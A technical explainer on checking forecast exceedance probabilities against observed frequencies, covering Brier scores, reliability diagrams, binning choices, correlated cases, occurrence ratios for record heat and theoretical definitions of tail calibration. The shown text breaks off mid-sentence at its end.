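# Checking forecast exceedance probabilities against observed frequencies, from common events to rare extremes

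## Forecast probabilities, observed frequencies and the baseline

Many forecasts give an exceedance probability, which is the probability that a quantity will go above a stated value, called the threshold. Examples are a 24% chance that tomorrow's temperature in a city will pass 30 °C, a 10% chance of more than 40 mm of rain in a day, and a 1% chance that a bank will lose more than a given sum. Forecast verification compares such probabilities with what happened afterwards. Its basic test is calibration, also known as reliability. If a forecaster gives a 24% chance on many occasions, the outcome should go above the threshold on about 24% of them.

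Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces the modern numerical rain forecast back to a 1920 article by Cleve Hallenbeck. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. In a sample of 85 rain forecasts, he found that the stated probabilities bore some relation to how often it rained, but that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale. The US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. These were exceedance probabilities with a very low threshold, since "rain" meant at least 0.01 inch at a particular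 measuring point. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported better results from American programmes, in which human forecasters were able to give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures.

### Why it takes many cases

Suppose a forecast gives a 24% chance that the temperature will exceed 30 °C, and it reaches 32 °C. The forecast may still have been right, because events with a 24% chance happen about one time in four. A high below 30 °C would not have confirmed the forecast either. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%.

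If the probabilities are right and the days are independent, the observed frequency over a thousand such forecasts should be near 24%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance departure) of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the probability and n the number of cases. That is 1.35 percentage points for a thousand days, so an observed frequency of 35% would be about eight standard deviations too high, which is too far to attribute to chance. For ten days the standard deviation is 13.5 points, and four hot days would be unremarkable. At a forecast probability of 1%, even a thousand cases produce only about ten exceedances, with a standard deviation of about three, which makes forecasts for rare thresholds harder to check. Cases are also often not independent, and a thousand neighbouring grid points under one heatwave carry far less information than a thousand separate summer days.

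Wilks describes a version of this argument that the meteorologist Edward Epstein published in 1966, when public rain forecasts were new. Epstein treated the true chance of rain behind a stated probability ρ as unknown, and gave his initial trust in the forecaster as much weight as L imaginary cases. After n real forecasts of ρ, of which r turned out wet, the best estimate of the true chance is (Lρ + r)/(L + n). Epstein set his own L at 10, so for a forecast of 50% he thought the true chance could plausibly lie anywhere from 20% to 80%. Ten forecasts with five wet days would narrow that range somewhat. A thousand forecasts with 400 wet days would move the estimate to 40.1%, and his initial trust would then barely affect it. Weather samples can be that large. Wilks cites about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half of 1980 alone.

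### How an ensemble yields a probability

Most exceedance probabilities for weather now start from a computer model rather than a forecaster's judgement. The model takes an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The estimate always contains small errors that grow over time, so forecasting centres run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 forecasts, called members, with small changes to the starting state and the model's physics, plus one unchanged "control" run, on a grid of about 9 km and up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*.

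The exceedance probability is the fraction of ensemble members above the threshold. If 12 of 50 members are above 30 °C, the probability is 12/50, or 24%. This calculation treats every member as equally likely. With 50 members, the result can only change in steps of two percentage points, so it cannot exactly match a true chance of 0.5%. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* warns that an event may still be possible when no member contains it, and suggests that 1–2% might be a fairer figure than 0%.

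The 24% applies to one place and one period. In ECMWF's example, the chance of more than 40 mm of rain can be 70% somewhere in Belgium but 10% at Brussels Airport. A check of the forecast must therefore count observed exceedances over the same area and hours, using measurements that may contain errors.

The members can come from a physics-based model or an AI model. A physics-based model, such as ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), computes each step from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI model, such as ECMWF's AIFS, learns from past weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

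### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster can pass the calibration test without knowing anything about the day ahead. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call a forecaster well calibrated if, for every probability x he states, it rains on a share x of the days when he states it. They point out, crediting Murphy and Winkler among others, that someone who states the base rate (the long-run frequency of the event over all cases) every day meets this definition perfectly. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecast of 20% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

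Three forecasters in that climate, Anna, Ben and Clara, are all calibrated. Anna always states 20%. Ben states 10% on half the days and 30% on the other half, and it rains on 10% and 30% of those days respectively. Clara states only 0% or 100% and is never wrong. They differ in what DeGroot and Fienberg call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to her forecasts could produce the other's, still calibrated. Adding noise could turn Clara's forecasts into Ben's and Ben's into Anna's, but it could not turn Anna's into Ben's. For many real pairs of forecasters, noise cannot turn either one's forecasts into the other's, so ranking everybody requires a score. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for Anna, 0.15 for Ben and 0 for Clara.

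Even the small difference between 0.16 and 0.15 can be worth money. Wilks describes the simplest such decision, in which a user can pay a fixed cost for protection or risk a larger loss. Say protection costs €25 and rain without protection costs €100, so that protecting pays whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. With Anna's forecasts, the user never protects and loses €20 a day on average. With Ben's, the user protects on the 30% days and the average falls to €17.50. With Clara's, it falls to €5. If protection cost €40 instead, Ben's forecasts would never change the decision and, like Anna's, would be worth nothing. According to Wilks, forecasts have economic value only if some of them change what the user would otherwise have done.

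### Fixed thresholds, local thresholds and false skill

Anna's forecast, the base rate, is the natural zero point for measuring usefulness. The usual measure is the Brier skill score, 1 − BS/BS_ref, where BS is the Brier score of the forecast and BS_ref is that of the reference, here the base rate. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the base rate gets 0. In the example in Brier's paper, which has ten forecasts and three rainy days, the forecaster scored 0.095 against 0.21 for a constant 30%, so the skill was about 0.55. These scores are on the modern scale; Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles both scores.

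For a single station, the base rate is how often that station exceeds the threshold. Across a continent, it depends on how the threshold is set. A fixed threshold, such as 15 mm of rain, is the same everywhere. A local threshold varies with the climate, such as the 99th percentile for that place and month, which by construction only 1% of days there exceed. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* includes charts for fixed rainfall thresholds from 1 to 20 mm and for temperatures 4 °C and 8 °C away from the local normal. Those temperature thresholds adjust only partly for local climate. The base rate still varies from place to place, because 8 °C above normal is unremarkable in a continental winter but extremely rare on a tropical island.

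Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill* that pooling places with different climates can make forecasts with no skill appear skilful. They imagined a planet with two islands where forecasting is impossible. Temperatures vary randomly around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event is a temperature above zero, and every forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. The measured skill should therefore be zero, but when they pooled 40,000 days from each island, it was positive and increased as the difference between the two climates grew.

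A forecaster who always states each island's own base rate would, with α = 1, forecast 84% for one island and 16% for the other. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.13, while always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.47. This apparent skill, which rises to 0.91 with α = 2, comes only from knowing which island each forecast is for. The forecaster is also perfectly calibrated in the pooled data.

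Pooling also gives places unequal weight. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras consider two dry days, each with a 5% forecast probability of rain above 5 mm. The skill is 0 at a place where the base rate is also 5%, and 0.96 at a place where it is 25%. The average is 0.48, but pooling the errors before taking the ratio gives 0.92, because the reference error is much larger at the wetter place. For heavy rain, the places where it is fairly common can therefore determine the pooled result for all places.

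The effect also appears in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of US forecasts, made one to two days ahead, for rain above 5 mm. They used a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that gives 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfection. When they pooled the whole country into a single table, the score was about 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class and averaged the results, it was about 0.28. The forecasts had skill, but pooling, the usual method, overstated it by nearly half.

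The pooled score can be defended as correct relative to a different reference, a forecaster who does not know the location. Hamill and Juras accept that the calculation is legitimate but say it should not be used. It rewards forecasts for climate differences that are known without a weather model, such as Seattle being wetter than Phoenix. The inflation also makes two models harder to compare, because both get the same undeserved credit and the difference between their scores shrinks.

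Hamill and Juras suggest either scoring places with similar base rates separately and then averaging the scores, or using a local percentile as the threshold. Separate scoring leaves few cases in each group, and if the base rate has to be estimated from those same cases, the reference forecast scores better than it should. A local percentile changes which event is being checked. A drain that overflows at 40 mm does so whether or not 40 mm is unusual for the town. It therefore seems best to keep a fixed threshold where the damage depends on it, and to compare the forecast with each place's own base rate. Hamill and Juras also recommend running the base rate itself through the scoring procedure to check that its score is zero.

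### What the forecast has to beat

The local base rate is the weakest baseline in common use. Comparing a forecast with it tests whether the forecast contains any information about today. A model that does not beat the base rate at some threshold is no use at that threshold, even if it performs well elsewhere.

A single numerical run is an odder baseline because it gives only one temperature, which implies an exceedance probability of either 0% or 100%. On a day when the true chance is 24%, a forecast of 0% has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 24%. An ensemble can therefore beat a single run on the Brier score just by giving intermediate probabilities, even if its underlying model is no better. The comparison shows what probabilities add to a yes-or-no forecast, but little about which model is better.

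New forecasting systems are usually compared with a raw numerical ensemble, most often the IFS ensemble, where the probability of exceeding a threshold is the fraction of members that exceed it. Beating this baseline is a real achievement because it is what forecasters already have. But raw ensembles have known faults that can be partly corrected. According to ECMWF's guidance, their low probabilities are often too low and their high probabilities are often too high. A new model might score better only because it doesn't have this bias.

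A post-processed ensemble has been statistically corrected using its past errors. If events given a 2% chance have happened 4% of the time, the correction raises later 2% forecasts to 4%. A new model that beats the raw ensemble but not the corrected one may add no information to the old forecasts. The post-processed ensemble is therefore the most demanding baseline for most purposes, but the correction requires an archive of past forecasts, and even a long archive holds few examples of the rarest events.

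## Comparing probabilities with frequencies at one threshold

Suppose an ensemble gives the chance of more than 20 mm of rain at one station on each of 1,000 days. For simplicity, it gives only three values: 2% on 900 days, 20% on 80 days and 60% on 20 days. To check these probabilities, we code each day as 1 if the station measured more than 20 mm and as 0 if it did not. Days with 21 mm and 90 mm both become a 1, so the check ignores severity, which is how far the outcome exceeds the threshold. We then group the days by forecast probability and average the 0s and 1s in each group to get the observed frequency.

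| Forecast probability | Days | Expected exceedances | Observed exceedances | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 20 | 25% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 46 | 42 | 4.2% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast probability, with a diagonal line where the two agree. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast, and a point above it means the event happened more often. Most diagrams add a small histogram showing how many forecasts were used to calculate each point. In this example, the point at 2% is based on 900 days and the point at 60% on only 20.

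The slope of the curve shows whether the forecasts are overconfident or underconfident. An overconfident forecaster makes low probabilities too low and high ones too high, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident forecaster stays too close to the base rate, so the curve is steeper. In the example, the observed frequency rises by 24 points between forecasts of 2% and 20%, which is steeper than the diagonal, and by 25 points between 20% and 60%, which is flatter. At face value, the ensemble is underconfident at the lower end and overconfident at the upper end, though 20 days is little evidence for the second judgement.

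### The occurrence ratio

A simpler check compares the observed and expected numbers of exceedances without grouping the forecasts. The 1,000 probabilities add up to 46 expected exceedances, and 42 occurred, so the occurrence ratio is 42/46 = 0.91. The ensemble therefore gave slightly too much probability overall; a ratio above 1 would mean it gave too little. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) defines the ratio for any threshold t as the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of 1 − Fᵢ(t), where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecast i gives to an outcome of t or less.

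The total number of exceedances can be close to the expected number even when the forecast probabilities are wrong. In the example there were 6 fewer exceedances than expected on the 2% days, 4 more on the 20% days and 2 fewer on the 60% days, and these errors partly cancel. In a more extreme case, the forecasts are the same but the 42 wet days are unrelated to them, so that 38 fall on 2% days, 3 on 20% days and 1 on a 60% day. The occurrence ratio is still 0.91, although only 1 in 20 of the days with a 60% forecast is wet.

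Errors can also cancel between regions. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, checked forecasts for 2022 against local heat records, meaning the highest temperature for that place and month in 1979–2017. One of their systems, a neural-network correction called STAC applied to the AI model Pangu-Weather, had an occurrence ratio of 0.93 over all land for forecasts one to seven days ahead. (Their tables give the inverse, so a 2 there is an occurrence ratio of 0.5.) They then sorted places by how far the record was above the local 99th percentile, relative to the usual variability. Among the 20% of places with the smallest gap, the ratio seven days ahead was 0.58, so little more than half as many records occurred as the forecasts implied.

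### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score of the example is 0.0323, but this number alone doesn't show how much of the error comes from poor calibration. Allan Murphy published a way to separate the parts in 1973. Let n_k be the number of forecasts with probability f_k, o_k the observed frequency in that group, b the base rate and N the total number of forecasts. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

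- reliability = Σ n_k (o_k − f_k)² / N
- resolution = Σ n_k (o_k − b)² / N
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The reliability term is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better. In the example it is (0.04 + 0.20 + 0.20)/1,000 = 0.00044. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate of 4.2%, so higher is better. Here it is (0.74 + 3.46 + 4.20)/1,000 = 0.0084. Uncertainty is 0.042 × 0.958 = 0.0402, which is also the score of a forecaster who predicts 4.2% every day. To five decimal places, the sum is 0.00044 − 0.00840 + 0.04024 = 0.03228.

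*RelDiag* (Kröner, Rust and colleagues, 2015), the manual for their plotting software, gives the Brier skill score as (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty when the base rate is the reference. In the example, the score is 0.20. Their diagram also has a line halfway between the diagonal and the base rate, and a group of forecasts adds to the skill only if its point is on the diagonal's side of that line. All three groups in the example add to the skill, but the 20 forecasts of 60% provide half of it. For rare events, the assessment of a whole forecasting system can therefore depend on a few days with high forecast probabilities.

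In the scattered case, where the occurrence ratio is also 0.91, the reliability term is 0.0086, about twenty times larger. Resolution is nearly zero. The Brier score is 0.0488, which is worse than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. In the example, a correction would replace 2% with 1.3%, 20% with 25% and 60% with 50%, which would lower the score only from 0.0323 to 0.0318. The remaining error comes from not knowing which days within each group will be wet, and only better information about the weather could reduce it.

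In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition to compare the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble with ECMWF's AI ensemble at British stations. Resolution generally fell as lead time increased. The physics-based ensemble had better resolution at first, but the AI ensemble had overtaken it by day five at a mid-range temperature threshold.

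The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate and shrinks as the event gets rarer. At a base rate of 0.1% it is 0.001, and a forecaster who says 0% every day also scores 0.001. A tiny Brier score at a high threshold therefore doesn't show skill. Brier scores are comparable only between forecasts for the same threshold and the same cases.

### How the choice of bins changes the picture

The example has only three forecast values. A real ensemble has dozens, and a statistical model may never give the same probability twice, so analysts usually sort the forecasts into ranges called bins. *Probability Verification*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes a tool that uses bins 10 percentage points wide and plots each at its midpoint of 5%, 15% and so on. The tool would plot the 900 forecasts of 2% at 5%. Against their observed frequency of 1.3%, the forecasts would then look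 almost four times too high, when they were really too high by a factor of 1.5. Plotting each bin at its average forecast avoids this error.

For rare events, wide bins also put nearly all the forecasts into the lowest bin, where forecasts of 0.1% and 9% count as the same. Wang and colleagues used narrower bins for low probabilities. For heat records, they compared STAC with WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble that they had post-processed with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which here fits a normal distribution to the ensemble's mean and spread. In the bin from 6% to 10%, both systems' forecasts averaged 8.0%. The observed frequency was 6.0% for STAC and 2.4% for WeatherNext 2 with EMOS. The average forecast from WeatherNext 2 with EMOS was therefore more than three times too high, although the gap of 5.6 points looks small on a diagram that runs from 0% to 100%.

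The position of the bin edges also matters. Suppose that the 80 forecasts of 20% were really 40 forecasts of 18%, with 11 exceedances, and 40 of 22%, with 9. A bin from 15% to 25% gives one point with an observed frequency of 25%. An edge at 20% gives two points, at 27.5% and 22.5%, and the curve falls where it should rise. The reliability term increases from 0.00044 to 0.00060, although the forecasts have hardly changed.

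Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, found the same problem in 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins looked drastically different. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin did not remove the instability. They say it can occur even in large datasets.

Their alternative, called CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher forecast probability should not go with a lower chance of the event. It sorts the forecasts and calculates the observed frequency for each distinct value. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, CORP merges the two groups and gives them their joint frequency, repeating this until the frequencies never fall. In the example, it would merge the forecasts of 18% and 22% and give both a frequency of 25%. It would leave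 the original three groups unchanged because their frequencies of 1.3%, 25% and 50% already rise. In such cases, the CORP measures of miscalibration and discrimination equal Murphy's reliability and resolution.

At Niamey, CORP showed that the raw ECMWF ensemble was overconfident. When 9 to 20 of its 52 members had rain, a forecast probability of 17% to 38%, the fitted frequency was 12.5%. When 21 to 42 members had rain, a forecast probability of 40% to 81%, the fitted frequency was 48%. The miscalibration term was 0.066 and the discrimination term 0.044, so the ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. Post-processing with EMOS made the forecasts reasonably calibrated, cutting miscalibration to 0.018, but discrimination also fell, to 0.030. A separate statistical model, built purely from data, had nearly the same miscalibration as EMOS but was better at telling wet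 days from dry ones, with a discrimination of 0.056.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP was closer to the true curve than fixed or adaptive bins in almost all settings. A small number of bins did slightly better only when the true curve was nearly flat. However, CORP assumes that the curve rises. If a fault in the model meant that rain really was less likely after a forecast of 22% than after one of 18%, CORP would smooth the dip away. With groups of 40 days this seems acceptable, since such a dip is far more likely to be chance.

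### What chance alone would produce

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts do not lie exactly on the diagonal. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars to show how far from it they might fall. The method assumes the forecast probabilities are correct and simulates outcomes from them, so that each day with a 20% forecast has a 20% chance of being wet. It then calculates the frequencies from these simulated outcomes as before. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the frequencies for each group forms its bar.

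In the example, the 90% bars run from 11 to 25 exceedances on the 2% days, 10 to 22 on the 20% days and 8 to 16 on the 60% days. The observed counts of 12, 20 and 10 all lie within their bars, so the apparent underconfidence and overconfidence could both be due to chance.

The reliability term leads to the same conclusion. Under perfect calibration, each group adds f_k(1 − f_k)/N to it on average, for a total of 0.00042 across the three groups, compared with 0.00044 in the example. If the 20% forecasts are split into 18% and 22%, the expected total is 0.00058 and the actual total is 0.00060. More groups produce more apparent miscalibration by chance alone, so a reliability term means little without knowing the number of groups and forecasts.

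A point inside its bar is weak evidence of calibration when the group is small. If the true chance on the 60% days were only 50%, the observed frequency over 20 days would still fall inside the bar about 87% of the time. In a diagram with ten points and 90% bars, about one point would fall outside its bar even if the forecast were calibrated, so one such point is little evidence of miscalibration.

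Confidence bands instead surround the observed curve and show which true frequencies are compatible with it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show directly whether chance could explain a departure from the diagonal. For rare events, confidence bands may be more useful because they show how much forecast error remains possible. For example, 10 wet days out of 20 are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

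### Raising the threshold

If N independent cases each have a small chance p of an exceedance, the number of exceedances has mean n = Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), which is close to √n. The relative standard error is therefore about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 events and 32% for 10. The number of cases without an event hardly matters, so the occurrence ratio has about the same relative error with ten exceedances in a million forecasts as with ten in a thousand.

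Detecting an occurrence ratio of 1.2 at two standard errors takes about 100 events. Collecting that many would take about 2,400 days at the example's base rate of 4.2%, but 100,000 days, or 274 years at one station, at a base rate of 0.1%. With ten events, the true expected number could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 (a 95% interval), so the forecast probabilities could be twice the correct value, or just over half of it, and still pass the check. Small ensembles add a separate error by distorting the forecast probabilities.

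The number of events can fall quickly as the threshold becomes more extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to count how often land temperatures in 2022 exceeded the historical record and three successively more extreme levels. For heat, there were 5,129 exceedances of the record, then 610, 28 and 4 at the more extreme levels. If these events were independent, the relative standard errors of the counts would be 1.4%, 4%, 19% and 50%. Cold records were broken less often, 1,665 times, but the counts at the more extreme levels fell more slowly, to 446, 203 and 157. A threshold too extreme for testing heat forecasts may therefore still be usable for cold.

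### Why 654 events can count as 13

Researchers avoid the wait of 274 years by pooling many places, but neighbouring places and successive days share the same weather. Suppose the cases come in groups of m places, and the outcomes of any two places in a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the count is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent cases, and the effective number of events is the actual number divided by the same factor. With groups of ten places that always exceed the threshold together, 100 events are equivalent to 10 independent events. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 18, and the relative standard error is 23% instead of the 10% for 100 independent events.

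Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, tested consistency bars that ignore correlation between forecast errors. They simulated 1,000 series of 400 successive forecasts that were perfectly calibrated but had correlated errors. Bars meant to contain 90% of the results contained only 54–67% with one pattern of correlation and 45–60% with a stronger one, so an analyst using them would often have rejected a well-calibrated forecast. Bars that accounted for the correlation contained 82–92%.

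Real forecasts of wind power in western Denmark were also checked over three periods. The bars were widest for the period with the most forecasts, 800 against 600 in each of the others, because its errors were more strongly correlated. In one of the shorter periods, the curve was far enough from the diagonal that a reader would probably have rejected the forecasts by eye, but it was still inside the bars.

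These tests looked at the whole forecast distribution. For yes-or-no events, Pinson and colleagues accept that independence may be a fair assumption, since forecasts of any one probability can be thinly scattered over the period. This is plausible for 20% forecasts of rain at a single station, but much less so for record heat across a continent, where high probabilities occur together. The simple significance tests in common use also treat all cases as independent. Allen and colleagues applied one to the occurrence ratio of post-processed rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe. For the best method, the p-value (the probability of a departure at least this large if the forecasts were calibrated) was 0.59 at 5 mm, 0.13 at 10 mm and 0.04 at 15 mm. Because nearby stations tend to get rain together, the evidence against calibration at 15 mm is weaker than 0.04 suggests.

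Block resampling is a common remedy. Wang and colleagues divided their 292 forecast start dates into 42 blocks of seven days, the last one shorter. They drew blocks at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample was as long as the original. Each date kept its complete map and all its forecasts for the following week, so a heatwave within a block was kept or dropped as a whole. They recalculated the occurrence ratio for 1,000 such samples and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

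Resampling in week-long blocks cuts longer heatwaves in two and treats the halves as independent, but longer blocks would leave fewer to draw from. If all the exceedances fell in one of the 42 blocks, 36% of the samples would contain no events. Because the samples all come from one year, they don't include variation between summers, so the intervals are probably too narrow for other years.

### Plotting the ratio against the threshold

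Plotting the occurrence ratio at a series of thresholds shows whether calibration holds as events get rarer. Van Velthoven and colleagues use a logarithmic vertical axis, which puts ratios of 0.5 and 2 equally far from 1. Each point needs its interval and its number of events. The figures below are from Wang and colleagues, with the ratios inverted. They cover 13.7 million combinations of place, start date and lead time. The standard deviation is for daily temperature at the same place and in the same month.

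| Threshold for daily maximum temperature | Exceedances | STAC (95% interval) | WeatherNext 2 with EMOS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile for the month | 307,394 | 1.02 (0.99–1.05) | 0.75 (0.73–0.78) |
| Historical record | 42,007 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) | 0.51 (0.46–0.56) |
| Record + 0.5 standard deviations | 6,106 | 0.98 (0.84–1.15) | 0.31 (0.24–0.37) |
| Record + 1 standard deviation | 654 | 1.09 (0.57–1.69) | 0.15 (0.07–0.25) |

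If the 654 exceedances in the last row were independent, the relative standard error would be about 4%. The width of STAC's interval implies roughly 28%, which is what 13 independent events would give. The error is larger partly because the same hot day at the same place can appear seven times, once for each lead time from one to seven days. By the same calculation, the 42,007 record exceedances are equivalent to about 770 independent events.

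The points on such a curve are not independent, because every value that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds all the lower ones. One badly forecast heatwave can shift several neighbouring points in the same direction.

STAC's ratio is close to 1 at all four thresholds, but at the highest one the data are also consistent with forecast probabilities that were nearly twice the right value, or only about 60% of it. For WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, the ratio falls steadily from 0.75 at the lowest threshold to 0.15 at the highest. The interval at the highest threshold is also wide in relative terms, but its upper end is 0.25, so the forecasts gave at least four times the right probability.

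## What theory says about calibration at rare thresholds

A rainfall forecast may give a 60% chance of more than 1 mm, a 20% chance of more than 20 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 80 mm. The probabilities for all thresholds make up the forecast distribution F, where F(t) is the probability of an outcome of t or less and 1 − F(t) is the exceedance probability. The natural definition of calibration at a single threshold is that the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Calibration of a whole distribution can be defined in several ways, and a forecast can meet one definition but fail another. The definitions that are easiest to check guarantee very little about calibration for rare events.

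### Four meanings of calibration

In this table, Y is the outcome, and the conditions must hold for every threshold t.

| Notion | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | average of F(t) over all forecasts = P(Y ≤ t) | An occurrence ratio of 1 at every threshold |
| Threshold calibration | P(Y ≤ t given F(t)) = F(t) | A reliability diagram on the diagonal at every threshold |
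| Probabilistic calibration | P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u from 0 to 1 | A flat histogram of the values F(Y), explained below |
| Auto-calibration | P(Y ≤ t given F) = F(t) | Outcomes that follow the forecast distribution in every group of cases with the same complete forecast |

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) shows that auto-calibration is the strongest of the four and implies the other three. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, since probabilities that are right within each group are also right on average. Marginal and probabilistic calibration don't imply each other, and both together don't imply threshold calibration. Threshold calibration implies probabilistic calibration under some technical conditions, but *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a forecast with three possible outcomes that is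 threshold calibrated and not probabilistically calibrated. For a single yes-or-no event, threshold, probabilistic and auto-calibration are equivalent, and marginal calibration is weaker.

The "sign-reversed forecaster", which Allen and colleagues take from earlier work, shows how weak marginal calibration is. Each day's temperature, measured from its long-run average, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and μ varies from day to day around zero. The forecaster knows μ but gets its sign wrong. When μ is 1, the true chance of exceeding 2 is 16% and he gives 0.1%. When μ is −1, the two probabilities are swapped. Because μ and −μ are equally likely, his average probability is correct at every threshold and the occurrence ratio is 1 everywhere, even though his forecasts are worse than giving the long-run average probability every day.

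Threshold calibration would expose him, but it can also miss errors. In an example from Gneiting and Resin, restated here as rainfall, a forecaster uses only three forecasts, each on a third of the days:

| Forecast for light, moderate and heavy rain | Actual frequencies on those days |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

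Two different forecasts, each issued on a third of the days, give heavy rain a probability of 25%. Heavy rain falls on 40% of the days with the first forecast and 10% of the days with the second, so its observed frequency over those days is exactly 25%. The errors also cancel for moderate-or-heavy rain, and the reliability diagram is perfect at both thresholds. The forecasts are also marginally and probabilistically calibrated. Yet anyone who looked at the complete forecast could learn that heavy rain has a 40% chance when the forecast is 50–25–25.

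Finding this error requires grouping days by their complete forecast. That is easy with three forecasts but nearly impossible with real ones, which almost never repeat exactly. Auto-calibration is therefore mostly an ideal, and forecasters check the weaker conditions instead.

### How opposite errors cancel

The most popular of these checks uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(Y). If a forecast gave a 70% chance of 28 °C or less and the temperature was 28 °C, the PIT value is 0.7. Under probabilistic calibration, each interval of width 0.1 from 0 to 1 contains a tenth of the PIT values, so their histogram is flat. Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1. For an ensemble, the usual counterpart is a histogram of the observation's rank among the members.

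A flat PIT histogram can come from forecasts that are all wrong. Allen and colleagues show this with several versions of an "unfocused forecaster", the simplest of which uses only uniform distributions. Suppose the temperature at some hour is always between 0 and 1 °C, with all values equally likely. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin and forecasts a uniform distribution either from −1 to 1 °C or from 0 to 2 °C. The PIT values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 under the colder forecast, and between 0 and 0.5 under the warmer one. Because the two forecasts are equally likely, the whole histogram is flat and the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated.

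His exceedance probabilities, however, are too high on average at high thresholds. The true chance of more than 0.9 °C is 10%, but the colder forecast gives 5% and the warmer one 55%. The average is 30%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.33. At 0.5 °C, the middle of the range, the ratio happens to be exactly 1, so a check there would have found nothing wrong. At 0.99 °C it is 0.04.

The PIT histogram doesn't show this because the PIT ranks each outcome within its own forecast, regardless of the outcome's size. A temperature of 0.99 °C has a PIT value of 0.995 under the colder forecast and 0.495 under the warmer one, so the highest temperatures are not all at the right-hand end of the histogram. Also, only 1% of the PIT values come from exceedances of the 99th percentile, so even a serious error among them barely changes the histogram's shape.

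### Splitting the tail into occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for the tail. They start from the identity

P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x given Y > t).

The first factor on the right, called occurrence, is the chance that the outcome exceeds the threshold. The other factor, called severity, describes how far the outcome goes beyond it. Occurrence is calibrated if the occurrence ratio P(Y > t)/E[1 − F(t)] approaches 1 as t rises towards the highest possible outcome, where E is the average over all forecasts.

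For severity, they apply the PIT to the part of the forecast above the threshold. For every outcome y that exceeds t, they calculate

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

If a forecast gives a 20% chance of more than 20 mm and a 5% chance of more than 40 mm, and 40 mm falls, then the excess PIT value is z = (0.95 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.75. This means that three quarters of the forecast probability above 20 mm was for amounts between 20 and 40 mm. Severity is calibrated if the excess PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as the threshold t rises. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light, and too many near 0 mean that it is too heavy.

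The transform measures every excess on the forecast's own scale. Comparing excesses directly in millimetres would make two very different heavy tails seem to agree at high thresholds. As the threshold rises, the chance that an excess is at least 10 mm tends to 1 for any heavy-tailed distribution and to 0 for tails lighter than exponential.

The combined ratio puts the two parts together:

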